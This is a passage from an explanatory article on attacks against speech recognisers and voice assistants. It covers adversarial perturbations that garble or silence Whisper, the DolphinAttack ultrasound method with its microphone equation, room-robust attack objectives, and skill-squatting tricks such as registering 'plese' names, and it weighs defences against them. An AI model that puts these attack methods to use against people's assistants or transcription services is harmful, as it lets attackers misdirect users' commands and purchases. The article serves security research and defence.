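minimise −log p(t | x + d) + α × average of max(level of d − hearing threshold, 0)

The average covers all frequencies. The second term adds nothing at frequencies where the perturbation stays below the threshold, however strong the perturbation is in absolute terms. The constant α sets how heavily the search penalises audible sound.

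They attacked Lingvo, a Google system that has an encoder and a decoder, as Whisper does. All 1,000 attacks on audiobook clips made Lingvo output exactly the target sentence. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error, so it was more accurate on the attackers' sentences than on the real ones.

When listeners heard a single clip and were asked whether it contained any noise, 23% said yes for these examples, compared with 19% for clean recordings and 66% for examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Listeners were better at telling the altered and clean recordings apart when they heard both, picking the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

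### Do these attacks work on Whisper?

Recognisers have become much more accurate since 2019, but someone who has their parameters can still disrupt them easily. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran an untargeted attack on 1,000 audiobook recordings. As a check, they also added random noise with the same size limit.

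| Change to the recording | Whisper base, WER | wav2vec 2.0 base, WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| Random noise, up to 1/1000 of the recording's peak | 5.21% | 3.89% |
| Attack, same limit | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Random noise, up to 1/50 of the peak | 6.14% | 5.23% |
| Attack, same limit | 95.52% | 34.12% |

The random noise had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbation, not its loudness. Good performance in noisy rooms is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. Listeners would probably notice the strongest attack, though. On a standard estimate of speech quality, the score for Whisper's recordings fell from 4.64 to 4.12 at the smaller limit and to 1.59 at the larger one.

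*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several published attacks on Whisper-small. Without an attack or a defence, the model's word error rate was 4.75%. Five attacks that add sound to the recording raised it to between 39.5% and 99.5%.

Unlike the other attacks, Muting Whisper, which had the 99.5% result, uses the special token that ends every Whisper transcript. The attacker adds a short sound before the speech. This sound makes the token the most probable first choice, so Whisper stops before writing a word. One such sound works on many recordings, so the attacker does not need to know what the victim will say. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that for smaller models, an attacker can make the sound less audible and keep most of its effect.

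Attacking live speech is harder because the attacker must play the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the next words from the start of a sentence, and trained a second network to turn that prediction into a perturbation. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the perturbations raised the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 model from 2% to 35.6%.

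That headline figure applies only if the attack takes no time to compute, but the team measured a computing time of about 0.6 seconds. In their tests with a delay of half a second or a second, the WER averaged about 18%, compared with 16% for a version that used only the sound, without a language model. Guessing the words seems to help much less when the delay is realistic.

All of these attacks on current models garble or suppress text. They are good evidence that someone can stop Whisper from transcribing a recording, but none of these experiments tested the harder task of making it transcribe a chosen command.

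### Ultrasound attacks exploit the microphone

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues published DolphinAttack, which sends commands to voice assistants as ultrasound, above the roughly 20 kHz limit of human hearing. Recognisers don't use these frequencies, so the attack depends on a flaw in the microphone.

An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound pressure s. A real one also adds a small term that depends on the square:

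output = a × s + b × s²

Suppose the attacker uses the command m to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, so that s = (1 + m) × cos(ωt). Squaring this gives:

s² = ½ × (1 + m)² × (1 + cos(2ωt))

Multiplying out the brackets leaves, among other terms, m by itself, which is the original command at ordinary speech frequencies. The microphone has in effect created speech that was never in the room, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly.

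The survey by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues reports that DolphinAttack worked on nine systems from about 1.5 metres. Schönherr and colleagues object that the attacker has to tailor the signal to a particular microphone, but the survey lists the attack as working with different equipment, so it is unclear how much effort each new device would take.

A manufacturer can address the physical cause with a microphone that responds less to ultrasound or a filter that acts before the squaring. Filtering high frequencies out of the recording is too late, because the command is already at speech frequencies.

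Filtering doesn't offer the same remedy for adversarial examples. Schönherr and colleagues note that the hidden information must lie in the frequency regions on which the recogniser was trained. Those are the frequencies of speech, so a filter that removed them would also remove the speech.

### Loudspeakers and echoes

When a loudspeaker plays an adversarial example, the microphone picks up the direct sound along with echoes off the walls, which arrive slightly later. These echoes leave speech fairly recognisable, but they usually stop a perturbation from working if it depends on the exact value of every sample.

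Qin and colleagues tested the problem with simulated rooms. Their masked examples, which had succeeded every time as files, failed every time in these rooms. They then searched for a perturbation that works on average across many rooms:

minimise the average over rooms r of −log p(t | r(x + d))

Here r(x + d) is the altered recording as it would sound in room r. The researchers used 1,000 simulated rooms for the search and tested the results in 100 others. About 63% of the attacks succeeded, but the perturbation was clearly audible. Adding the masking term lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean recordings. The researchers acknowledge that even these examples do not fully work when played aloud in real rooms.

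Other attacks have worked through real loudspeakers, usually at short range and often with audible noise. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) tried to design attacks that didn't depend on a known model or particular loudspeakers, and accepted noise-like audio in return. A later attack, Devil's Whisper, hid commands in clean-sounding audio without access to the target model's parameters. Light Commands uses a laser aimed at the microphone instead of sound.

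| Attack | What a person hears | Parameters needed? | Approximate distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Voice Commands*, on phones | noise | no | 3.5 m | Carlini and colleagues |
| *Hidden Voice Commands*, on Sphinx | noise | yes | 0.5 m | Carlini and colleagues |
| *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks* | noise | no | 0.3 m | Abdullah, Warren and colleagues |
| Commands hidden in songs | music | yes | 1.5 m | Abdullah, Warren and colleagues |
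| Devil's Whisper | clean-sounding audio | no | up to 2 m | Abdullah, Warren and colleagues |
| DolphinAttack | nothing | no | 1.5 m | Abdullah, Warren and colleagues |
| Light Commands | nothing | no | 110 m | Abdullah, Warren and colleagues |

These distances come from different devices and rooms, so they give only a rough idea of each attack's reach. The survey found just one attack that worked over a telephone network, and it was untargeted.

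### Attacking an unknown model

Companies such as Amazon and Apple keep the details of their recognisers secret, so an attacker who wants to use gradients normally has to build the adversarial example on another model and rely on it transferring to the company's recogniser. This often works in image recognition.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found that adversarial audio made to fool one speech recogniser almost never fools another. It failed even when they trained both recognisers with the same design, data, settings and starting random numbers. They attribute this to graphics processors, which introduce small random differences during training. The two recognisers end up with slightly different boundaries between one transcript and another, and the perturbation fits only the boundaries of the model it was made for.

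*Hidden Voice Commands* and DolphinAttack avoid this problem because they exploit feature extraction or the microphone, which differ less between products. The survey also makes an exception for models that share an origin. Commands hidden in songs to fool Kaldi also worked on iFlytek, a Chinese commercial system, but failed on DeepSpeech. This is probably because iFlytek had fine-tuned a public Kaldi model, which would fit the high error rates that Nafez and colleagues caused in fine-tuned models.

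According to the survey's text, that attack is the only gradient-based one to have shown any transfer. But the survey's table also marks Devil's Whisper as transferable, and lists it as a targeted black-box attack that worked on three systems with about 1,500 queries. So "almost never" describes the chances of an attacker who makes an example on one model without querying the target system, and being able to query the target while preparing the attack improves those chances.

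*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the negative finding more directly. It argues that examples fail to transfer when they fit one model too closely, and that more robust perturbations transfer better. In its tests, five of ten commands transferred to other models at a moderate SNR. But for some systems the experimenters checked the top five or ten candidate transcripts, so an assistant might not have acted on a few of these commands.

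Newer work suggests that untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones, at least between similar models. This makes sense because any wrong transcript will do, rather than one chosen sentence. Xie and colleagues made perturbations for wav2vec 2.0 and tried them on HuBERT, which also takes raw sound and has a CTC output. HuBERT's word error rate rose from about 2% to as much as 19%. The same perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small.

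Whisper-small resisted perturbations made for a very different model, but it is not more robust in general. Its error rate was 99.5% in Liao and colleagues' tests. In the opposite direction, they found that most attacks made on Whisper-small had little effect on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, although their own method, which resynthesises the speech instead of adding noise, transferred better.

### Has anyone used these attacks outside research?

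None of these studies reports anyone using altered audio against a real victim. The closest event is one Schönherr and colleagues mention, in which Amazon devices reacted to purchase commands in television commercials. The commands were ordinary speech that anyone in the room could hear.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful hidden command would look like an accidental wake-up. In either case, the owner would find an order that nobody remembered placing and a normal-looking transcript in the assistant's history.

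A criminal who wants to control a smart speaker has simpler options, such as playing an audible command while the owner is out. A service that transcribes uploaded recordings with an unmodified public model such as Whisper looks like a more realistic target, because the attacker can download the same parameters and submit the altered file directly, without playing it aloud.

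## Does a language model repair the recogniser's errors?

A language model can undo some of the errors described so far, because many wrong transcripts make little sense. Suppose a recogniser outputs "ask lift for a ride" instead of the identical-sounding "ask Lyft for a ride". A language model's training text contains many sentences about ordering rides from Lyft and very few about asking a lift for anything, so a model that corrects the recogniser's transcript will probably change "lift" to "Lyft".

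The same preference can also introduce errors. A gym might have a skill named Lift. "Ask Lift for a workout" is still easy to interpret, but "ask Lift for a price" fits both the gym and the ride-hailing company Lyft, and the model will tend to choose Lyft because that name appears more often in its training text. The correction can then send the customer's request to the wrong company even if the recogniser output the right name.

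### Error rates before and after correction

Correction can help a lot when the recogniser is weak. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, tested it on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. A recogniser listed its five best candidates for each sentence, and a language model used them to write a corrected version. GPT-5.1 cut the WER from 13.5% to 8.9% on a public set of recordings. GPT-5.1's training data might have included those sentences, so the researchers also recorded sentences that were not available online. On these, the WER fell from 21.1% to 13.8%.

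Choosing the best of the five candidates every time would still have left error rates of 9.6% and 18.0%, so GPT-5.1 must have supplied words that the recogniser missed. In one sentence, the speaker said "mar" ("only"), the candidates had "mat", "moat" or "hat", and GPT-5.1 restored "mar". On the public set, it fixed 1,751 errors and added 422. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, made the transcripts of that set slightly worse unless the researchers trained it for the task.

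*Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives an idea of how much such new mistakes raise the error rate. GPT-4 lowered one recogniser's WER from 31.11% to 24.26%. When the experimenters kept only the corrections that helped, the rate fell to 21.91%. A real product can't select corrections this way, because it would need the correct transcript first.

A language model is less likely to help when the recogniser is already accurate, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct words to spoil. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found large gains where the initial WER was high, but occasional small losses where it was low. In *RECOVER* (2026), GPT-4o reduced errors in names by up to 48.9% relative to Whisper's original transcripts. But a high initial WER doesn't guarantee a gain. On a set of extremely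 noisy recordings in the same paper, the methods that merged several candidate transcripts raised the overall WER from 35.8% to at least 40%, while choosing one of the candidates avoided this increase.

### Correct words that the correction breaks

A single error rate hides how much a corrector changes. If it repairs thirty words and spoils thirty others, the WER stays the same. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, therefore counted the two separately:

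fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed) / words spoken

In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own transcripts without the audio. On three sets of recordings, it introduced at least one error into 12.8% to 31.9% of the transcripts that had been perfect. When it also had the audio, the figure was 1.0% to 2.6%. In one medical dictation, the text-only correction changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Some of the other changes affected only spelling, so not all of the errors matter.

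The researchers also gave Gemini the transcripts of separate recognisers. The last two columns here follow from the changes they report.

| Recordings | Recogniser alone, WER | Corrected from text | Corrected from text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on scientific topics | 3.95% | 3.26% | 1.78% |
| Russian audiobooks | 7.29% | 6.81% | 5.64% |
| English medical dictation | 16.06% | 16.11% | 14.54% |

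The instructions differed between the two kinds of correction, so the audio may not deserve all the credit.

In one medical recording, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and Whisper wrote "oxyconosol". The text-only correction changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Both errors count as one wrong word in the WER, but the second is more serious because a reader might query "oxyconosol", whereas "oxycontin" looks like a normal prescription. When given the audio, Gemini output the right drug name.

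*Listen to the Latents* (2026) reports that most of its system's edits, right and wrong, involved specific expressions such as the names of people, organisations and brands. Skill squatting also relies on such names. A corrector might defeat one attack by changing "cat fax" back to "cat facts", but an attacker who can query the whole system can look for names it still gets wrong. None of these studies tested correction against a squatted name.

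### Text where nobody spoke

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the audio contains little or no speech, Whisper's built-in language model generates a fluent sentence that nobody said. Researchers call this hallucination.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and tends to cause long pauses. Whisper's invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers ran every recording twice, looked for extra words that differed, and checked the results by hand. They found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any text that Whisper invented identically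 both times.

Some of the additions were harmless, but 38% of the affected transcripts contained violence, a made-up person or illness, or a false sign of authority such as a website address. After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" It added text to 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others.

By December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same recordings. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could easily miss failures of the other services.

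Later tests found the problem in other recognisers too. *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a paper on whispered speech, tested several newer models on noise alone. The table shows how often different recognisers produced text when there was no speech.

| Recogniser | Sound | Share of clips with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | silence with room noise | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
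| Whisper large-v3 | assorted non-speech sounds | 86.9% | Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* |
| Whisper small | silence, noise and music | 96.2% | Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows* |
| Qwen3-ASR | noise | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) |
| Funasr-ASR | noise | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

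The rates come from different sounds and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the models. In another test, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced text for only 40.3% of non-speech inputs. On ordinary speech, invented text is much rarer. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports average rates between 0.014% and 0.397% for four recent recognisers, depending on the model and the kind of speech.

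The simplest remedy is a separate speech detector that keeps other sounds from reaching the recogniser. In tests by Borodin and colleagues, one detector cut Whisper small's rate from 96.2% to 1.3%, at a setting that allowed it to reject up to 10% of speech clips. Retraining the token that ends a transcript cut the rate to 0.2%, but Whisper then returned nothing for 67.7% of speech clips. The Muting Whisper attack is designed to cause the same failure.

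Zolkepli found a similar trade-off in a Malay version of Whisper whose training included sounds without speech. It wrote words on just 16.7% of the silent clips but recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases. He therefore trained Whisper on both silence, which it should leave blank, and recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. It still invented words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, which were chosen because they had made a recogniser fail.

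### Can context protect against altered sound?

A recogniser that relies more on context might be harder to mislead with a faint perturbation. An attack by Xie and colleagues, which uses a language model to guess the speaker's next words, offers some evidence for this. Its strongest result was a word error rate of 35.6% for wav2vec 2.0 after one second of clean speech, compared with only 20.6% after four seconds. The researchers suggest that a longer clean start gives the recogniser more context, but the longer tests also used longer recordings.

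They also suggest that context helps explain why the same perturbations barely affected Whisper-small, whose decoder can use the surrounding words to override a damaged sound. But Whisper also differs in its training data and input features, and context doesn't protect it from attacks designed for it.

The language model's contribution to the attack itself is less clear. Xie and colleagues replaced its guesses with the recogniser's own transcript of the words under attack. This gave the attack better information but weakened it in its best setting, where the WER fell to 23.5%. So the attack doesn't need an accurate guess, and the gain may have more to do with how the extra text affects the attack's training.

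Context offers even less protection against a targeted attack. A command such as "open the front door" is a normal request to an assistant, so the text gives a language model no sign that it needs correcting.

### The right words, the wrong action

An assistant can also fail when its transcript is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind DolphinAttack, studied this in *Life after Speech Recognition* with a tool called LipFuzzer. The tool is named after fuzzing, which means testing software by feeding it many slightly altered inputs.

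LipFuzzer changes the pronunciation, vocabulary or grammar of a skill's name or a sample command. The researchers drew 498 kinds of change from linguistics and English-teaching material, then used recordings of volunteers to estimate how likely people were to make each one. A synthetic voice speaks the altered commands to a real device to test whether they still work.

To see where ordinary requests go wrong, the team first asked forty people to remember and repeat commands for thirty Alexa skills. Of 312 usable recordings, 119 failed. People typed out the failed requests, and a synthetic voice read Alexa the 109 on which two typists agreed. The researchers checked that Alexa transcribed this clear speech correctly, but 84 of the 109 requests still failed.

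The mistakes were often small. One speaker asked for "Airport Security Line Waiting Time" when the skill's name was "Airport Security Line Wait Times". Even if the recogniser had transcribed this perfectly, Alexa would have failed to match it to the skill. People who use a skill every day probably make fewer mistakes than volunteers repeating an unfamiliar name, so the 38% failure rate probably overstates how often ordinary use fails.

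An attacker can also register these errors as skill names. Zhang and colleagues created "The True Bank Skill" and four imitations, with names such as "The Truth Bank Skill". They played Alexa recordings of thirty people asking for the real skill, and three of the imitations opened.

The team then applied LipFuzzer to random samples of skills from the public stores and rated 71.5% of 1,000 Alexa skills and 29.5% of 200 Google ones as vulnerable. A skill counted as vulnerable even if Alexa only replied that it couldn't find the skill. That leaves an opening for an attacker but doesn't mean that anyone has used it. Google's figure may be lower partly because of its looser matching. At the time, Amazon accepted small deviations only after a user had installed a skill.

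Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home now use large language models to interpret requests, so the 2019 percentages don't describe them. A language model should easily match "Waiting Time" to "Wait Times", but it can't determine whether someone who says "Truth Bank" misspoke or wants a different company with that name.

### Models that take in sound directly

Some newer systems give the language model the recording itself, so it can use the sound to settle a doubtful word, which a model that receives only text cannot do. The results for Gemini suggest that this helps, but the benefit varies between models. When Kudryavtsev and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT Audio both a transcript and the recording, its corrections raised the WER by more than eight percentage points on two of the three sets.

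Noise also remains a problem. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two models that accept sound. They seldom invented text for speeches in the European Parliament, but did so for up to 20% of samples from noisier phone calls. Attackers can use sound to try to bypass an audio model's safety rules, which is a separate problem from mishearing.

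The two designs leave different evidence. If an assistant passes text from a recogniser to a language model, the company can save that text, and a user can later compare it with what they said. But if there is a correction step, the history might show only the corrected version, and a user who reads "loss of hearing" there can't tell that the first transcript was right.

A model that takes audio as input may never transcribe the request. The company can add a transcript to the user's history by running a separate recogniser or asking the same model to transcribe the recording, but either transcript may differ from the interpretation the model acted on. When Kudryavtsev and colleagues had Gemini transcribe the medical recordings again with different instructions, its WER fell from 17.65% to 15.12%, so some of the transcripts must have differed. A history could therefore show "ask Lyft for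 a ride" even though the model had acted on something else. A record of the action, such as which company received the order and what the order was for, would be a better check.

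## Can rules about names stop sound-alike attacks?

A record of which company received an order helps only after the order has gone through. A skill store can act earlier, because a squatter needs a published name and the store decides which names to publish. It could refuse any name that duplicates an existing name, sounds too similar to one, or adds a word like "please" to one. The assistant could also match each request against only a short list, such as the skills a user has installed.

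### Banning duplicate names

Google gave each invocation name to only one application on its assistant, but Amazon let skills share names. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, collected the listings of 58,725 skills from Amazon's US store in January 2020. They found 9,948 that shared an invocation name with at least one other skill, including 81 called "space facts".

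Amazon has not explained how Alexa chooses between skills with the same name, so the researchers tested pairs of them on three new accounts. The skill with more ratings opened in 40 of the 50 pairs. The paper describes that skill as 16 times more likely to open, but 16 is an odds ratio.

This could protect established skills, since a squatter's new skill starts with no ratings. But Alexa's choice may lead to the ratings, rather than the reverse, because a skill that Alexa opens automatically appears in the user's app, where it is easy to rate. To check, the researchers published two skills of their own under the same unused name, about ten days apart. Alexa opened the newer one on all three accounts. It still did so after twelve volunteers rated the older skill. The test covered only one pair, but it shows that ratings don't always protect an older skill.

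A ban on duplicates would prevent this, but it would cause some problems for honest developers. Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) point out in *SkillFence* that Amazon would have to decide which of the thousands of existing duplicates to remove. Someone could also register a company's name first and demand money for it, as happens with web addresses. According to the paper, outside developers had already taken names on Google's assistant that overlapped with those of Lyft and Papa John's.

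The ban also does nothing about sound-alikes, because it compares spelling. "Capital Won" is not a duplicate of "Capital One", although "won" and "one" are both W AH N. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019), in *Dangerous Skills*, submitted an application called "walk log" to Google as an imitation of "work log", and it passed Google's checks. (This is a different group from the ones behind DolphinAttack and LipFuzzer.)

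### Banning added words

A squatter can also use the target's exact name and add a word. Zhang and colleagues found that both Alexa and Google Assistant matched a request to the longest registered name that fitted it, so "Tell me funny cat facts" opened "funny cat facts" instead of "cat facts". The rule is reasonable, because without it the skill with the longer name might never open. But it also lets a skill called "sleep sounds please" open instead of "sleep sounds" when a user says "open sleep sounds please".

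Many people do talk to assistants this way. In a survey, 64% of 105 Echo owners and 55% of 51 Google Home owners said they had used the phrase "open Sleep Sounds please". The multiple-choice question might have encouraged people to say yes, so the researchers also asked for examples in the users' own words. Half of the Echo owners and 41% of the Google Home owners included "please" at least once.

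The team then picked ten skills at random from each store, created test skills with an extra word in the name, and had a synthetic voice ask for them.

| Word added to the target's name | Attacks that worked on Alexa | Attacks that worked on Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "please" after it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "my" before it | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "the" before it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "app" after it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
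| "plese" after it | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| "mai" before it | not tested | 10 of 10 |

Google apparently filtered out names with suspicious words, but the filter was easy to avoid. It seems to have checked spelling, while the assistant accepted a name that sounded right. An attacker could therefore register a different spelling of "please", and the victim would still say the word normally.

A better filter would convert names to phonemes before checking them, so that "plese" counts as "please". It would have to guess how invented words are pronounced. Of the 9,120 different words that Zhang and colleagues found in Alexa invocation names, 1,564 were missing from a standard pronunciation dictionary, so the team trained a neural network to predict their pronunciations. The filter would also need a complete list of the words people add before or after a name. The researchers compiled 11 beginnings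 and 6 endings from their survey, but acknowledged that these can't cover every variation.

They also published four skills in Amazon's store to see whether real customers would open them by mistake. The target was the store's most-reviewed skill, which people opened by saying "sleep sounds". A fifth skill, "incredible fast sleep", served as a control because nobody was likely to confuse its name with another.

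Over three weeks, "sleep sounds please" had 325 users and the control had 200. Users of "sleep sounds please" made about twice as many requests that the skill didn't understand (1.11 each, compared with 0.56). They also quit more often without playing a sound (0.73 times each, compared with 0.11). Across the attack skills, more than 20% of the requests that the skills didn't understand were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. So some customers had reached the wrong skill, though the data can't show how many of the 325 had.

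### How often do assistants mishear skill names?

A rule about similar sounds has to account for the recogniser's actual errors. Zhang and colleagues measured these on 100 randomly chosen skills from each store. They collected the transcripts with a helper skill, as Kumar and colleagues had done. Two synthetic voices and twenty people, nineteen of them native English speakers, then said "open" followed by each name.

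| Voice | Alexa: names misheard | Alexa: skills misheard every time | Google: names misheard | Google: skills misheard every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's synthetic voice | 125 of 500 | 17 of 100 | 42 of 500 | 7 of 100 |
| Google's synthetic voice | 104 of 500 | 17 of 100 | 26 of 500 | 4 of 100 |
| People, average for each | 115 of 200 | 45 of 100 | 21 of 200 | 6 of 100 |

The figures for people overstate how predictable the errors are, because each person said each name only twice and could easily be misheard both times by chance. The synthetic voices said each name five times.

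Most of these errors would have been harmless by themselves. If Alexa heard "captain one", for example, it could still open Capital One, because it accepted a close match when no skill had the misheard name. An attacker removes this protection by registering a skill under the misheard name. When the team did this in the developers' test mode, the attack skills received 108 of 170 synthetic-voice requests on Alexa and 30 of 55 on Google. With human speakers, more than half of the attack skills in a small sample opened every time.

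Some of the successful names looked little like their targets. "Florida state quiz" took requests meant for "Florida snake quiz", and a reviewer might notice that similarity. But "read your app" took requests meant for "rent Europe", and a person comparing the written names would probably see no connection.

### Rejecting names with similar phonemes

Kumar and colleagues suggested that Amazon check the words and phonemes of each new name against those of existing names. They likened this to how companies that sell web addresses often refuse ones that look almost identical to a well-known address.

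The simplest phoneme check counts the changes needed to turn one name into the other. "Coal" and "call" differ only in their vowel, so a check that rejects names one change apart or less would block this pair, which worked as an attack every time in the 2018 trials. It would also block "sail" and "sale", which need no changes.

"Mill" and "no" show the problem with rejecting names that are only a few phoneme changes apart. Turning M IH L into N OW takes three changes: replacing M with N, replacing IH with OW and deleting L. The names have no phoneme in common, yet the squatted skill "No" opened in 84.6% of the trials. A limit of three changes would stop this attack, but it would also prevent the store from having both "Cat Facts" and "Dog Facts", because "cat" (K AE T) and "dog" (D AO G) are also three changes apart.

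One possible improvement is to weight the changes, as Schönherr and colleagues did for wake words. Zhang and colleagues took their weights from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in a dictionary, such as the two common ways to say "either". They reasoned that a swap matters less if it often separates two accepted pronunciations of the same word:

cost(a, b) = 1 − (swaps of a for b + swaps of b for a) / (occurrences of a + occurrences of b)

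Suppose two vowels each occur 1,000 times and each replaces the other 300 times. Swapping them adds 1 − 600/2,000, or 0.7, to the distance between two pronunciations. Swapping two sounds that never replace each other adds 1. "Coal" and "call" differ only in their vowel, so the distance between them is at most 1. The distance between "mill" and "no" is probably nearly 3, since English words seldom have one accepted pronunciation with M and another with N.

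The researchers set their limit at 1. But when they applied the same formula to the errors in their recognition tests, the result was 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for people. Their scanner would therefore miss many confusions they had observed.

Even at this cautious limit, it flagged 4,718 of the 19,670 third-party skills in Amazon's store, or 24%. Many had the same name as another skill, and leaving out identical spellings reduced the number to 2,630, or 13%. A store with this rule would have to reject or review about one skill in eight, most of them presumably legitimate, and the rule would still allow "No" alongside "Mill".

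Kumar and colleagues' figure of 72.5% for potentially squattable names also counts names whose sound-alikes nobody has registered. The store wouldn't have to reject all of these names, but it would have to stop other developers from registering sound-alikes for nearly three-quarters of its skills.

Longer names are easier to check if the formula divides the distance by the length of the name, as Hooda and colleagues do. For example, Kumar and colleagues suggest "No Valley Guide" as a way to squat a real skill called "Mill Valley Guide". The names share most of their sounds, so a length-adjusted rule could flag them, but "Mill" and "No" alone would still look unrelated.

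A more direct check is to play recordings of the new name to the recogniser and compare the transcripts with the names already in the store. The store would also have to test recordings of existing names, because the dangerous error is often that the recogniser mishears an old name as the new one. If recordings of "mill" regularly come out as "no", the store can refuse "No" without knowing why the error occurs. Both research groups ran much the same test from outside Amazon, with recordings from a few dozen people. Amazon could use far more voices, which it would need to find errors that affect only one region or accent.

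The results would not last, though, because an update to the recogniser can make it confuse two skills that passed the test years earlier. According to Amazon's *Choose the Invocation Name for a Custom Skill*, developers cannot change a skill's invocation name after publication, so neither developer could easily resolve the confusion by renaming their skill.

### Matching against a short list

The assistant can avoid most of these conflicts by considering fewer names. Suppose L is the list of skills a user has installed. Instead of looking for the most probable text overall, the recogniser looks for the most probable entry on the list:

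ŷ = argmax over y in L of p(y | x)

If the allowed list L contains "Fitbit" but not "Phitbit", a request for Fitbit can't open Phitbit, however similar the names sound. A phone that dials only saved contacts works the same way. The rule doesn't require measuring phonetic distance, and it blocks "No" as easily as "Call".

But a list also makes the recogniser choose an entry when none is right. Suppose someone says "open lists", and the list contains only Lyft, Fitbit and Spotify. The recogniser might correctly give most of the probability to "lists", with 0.02 for "Lyft" and 0.001 for each of the other two entries. If the software considers only the three entries and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, Lyft gets 0.02 / 0.022, or about 91%, so a poor match looks like a confident one. Likewise, "call Anna" may reach Hannah if there is no Anna in the contacts.

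The usual remedy is to let the system return "none of these" when even the best match is weak. This requires a threshold, with the same trade-off as in a wake-word detector. A short list can also help an attacker whose name is on it. Kumar and colleagues suspected this had happened in the cases where their attack always worked.

The list must therefore exclude squatters from the start. Alexa used to require users to enable a skill before opening it, which had roughly this effect. Now opening a skill by voice also enables it, so a single mistake can put an impostor on the list.

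### Building the list from a user's history

Hooda and colleagues tried to restore the protection without asking users to choose. Their browser extension, SkillFence, checks which websites a person visits and which Android apps they have installed. Someone who often uses Fitbit's website probably means Fitbit when they say the name, so the extension enables the Fitbit skill and disables others that sound similar.

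It first has to find the real Fitbit skill. The store page is little help because an attacker can copy its contents, so the researchers looked for a link to the skill on the company's own website, where an impostor can't normally add one.

Alexa followed the settings in their tests. They took 106 pairs of skills with similar-sounding names and had a synthetic voice ask for one skill in each pair. With neither skill enabled, Alexa opened the right one 62 times, a wrong one 30 times and nothing 14 times. With the right skill enabled and the other disabled, Alexa opened the right one 96 times, nothing 10 times and never the wrong one.

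The researchers then used data from 116 Alexa owners to simulate how well SkillFence would guess their wishes. The paper's headline figures are easy to misread:

- SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need. This is 100% minus a false rejection rate of 9.17%, the chance that SkillFence disables a skill the user needs. It is not the share of attacks that failed.
- The false acceptance rate was 19.83%. This is the chance that a squatting skill stays enabled because SkillFence misses it. The researchers counted any unused skill with a name close to that of a used one as squatting, so most of these were probably ordinary skills.

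These figures depend on some manual work. The researchers found that 72 of the 162 skills people used were missing from SkillFence's table because no website linked to them, so they checked and added these by hand. (Elsewhere the paper seems to treat 72 as the number that did have links.) Of the 3,659 skills in the store that connect to a user's account with another company, only 474 had a suitable link. Without more links, SkillFence would often have no basis for choosing a skill, and Alexa would choose as before.

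When the team replayed requests for all the skills people used, wrong openings fell from 23 to 6. Four of those six skills had no link and two had no matching history. Setup took about an hour because the extension had to change the skills one at a time.

SkillFence also needs a phonetic limit to decide which similar-sounding skills to disable, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a phoneme rule. In the tests, every skill opened by mistake had a name within that limit of the intended one. But the tests used existing names, and an attacker can search for a new name that is an exception and register it. SkillFence also can't do much for a company the user has never dealt with online.

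### What do the stores enforce?

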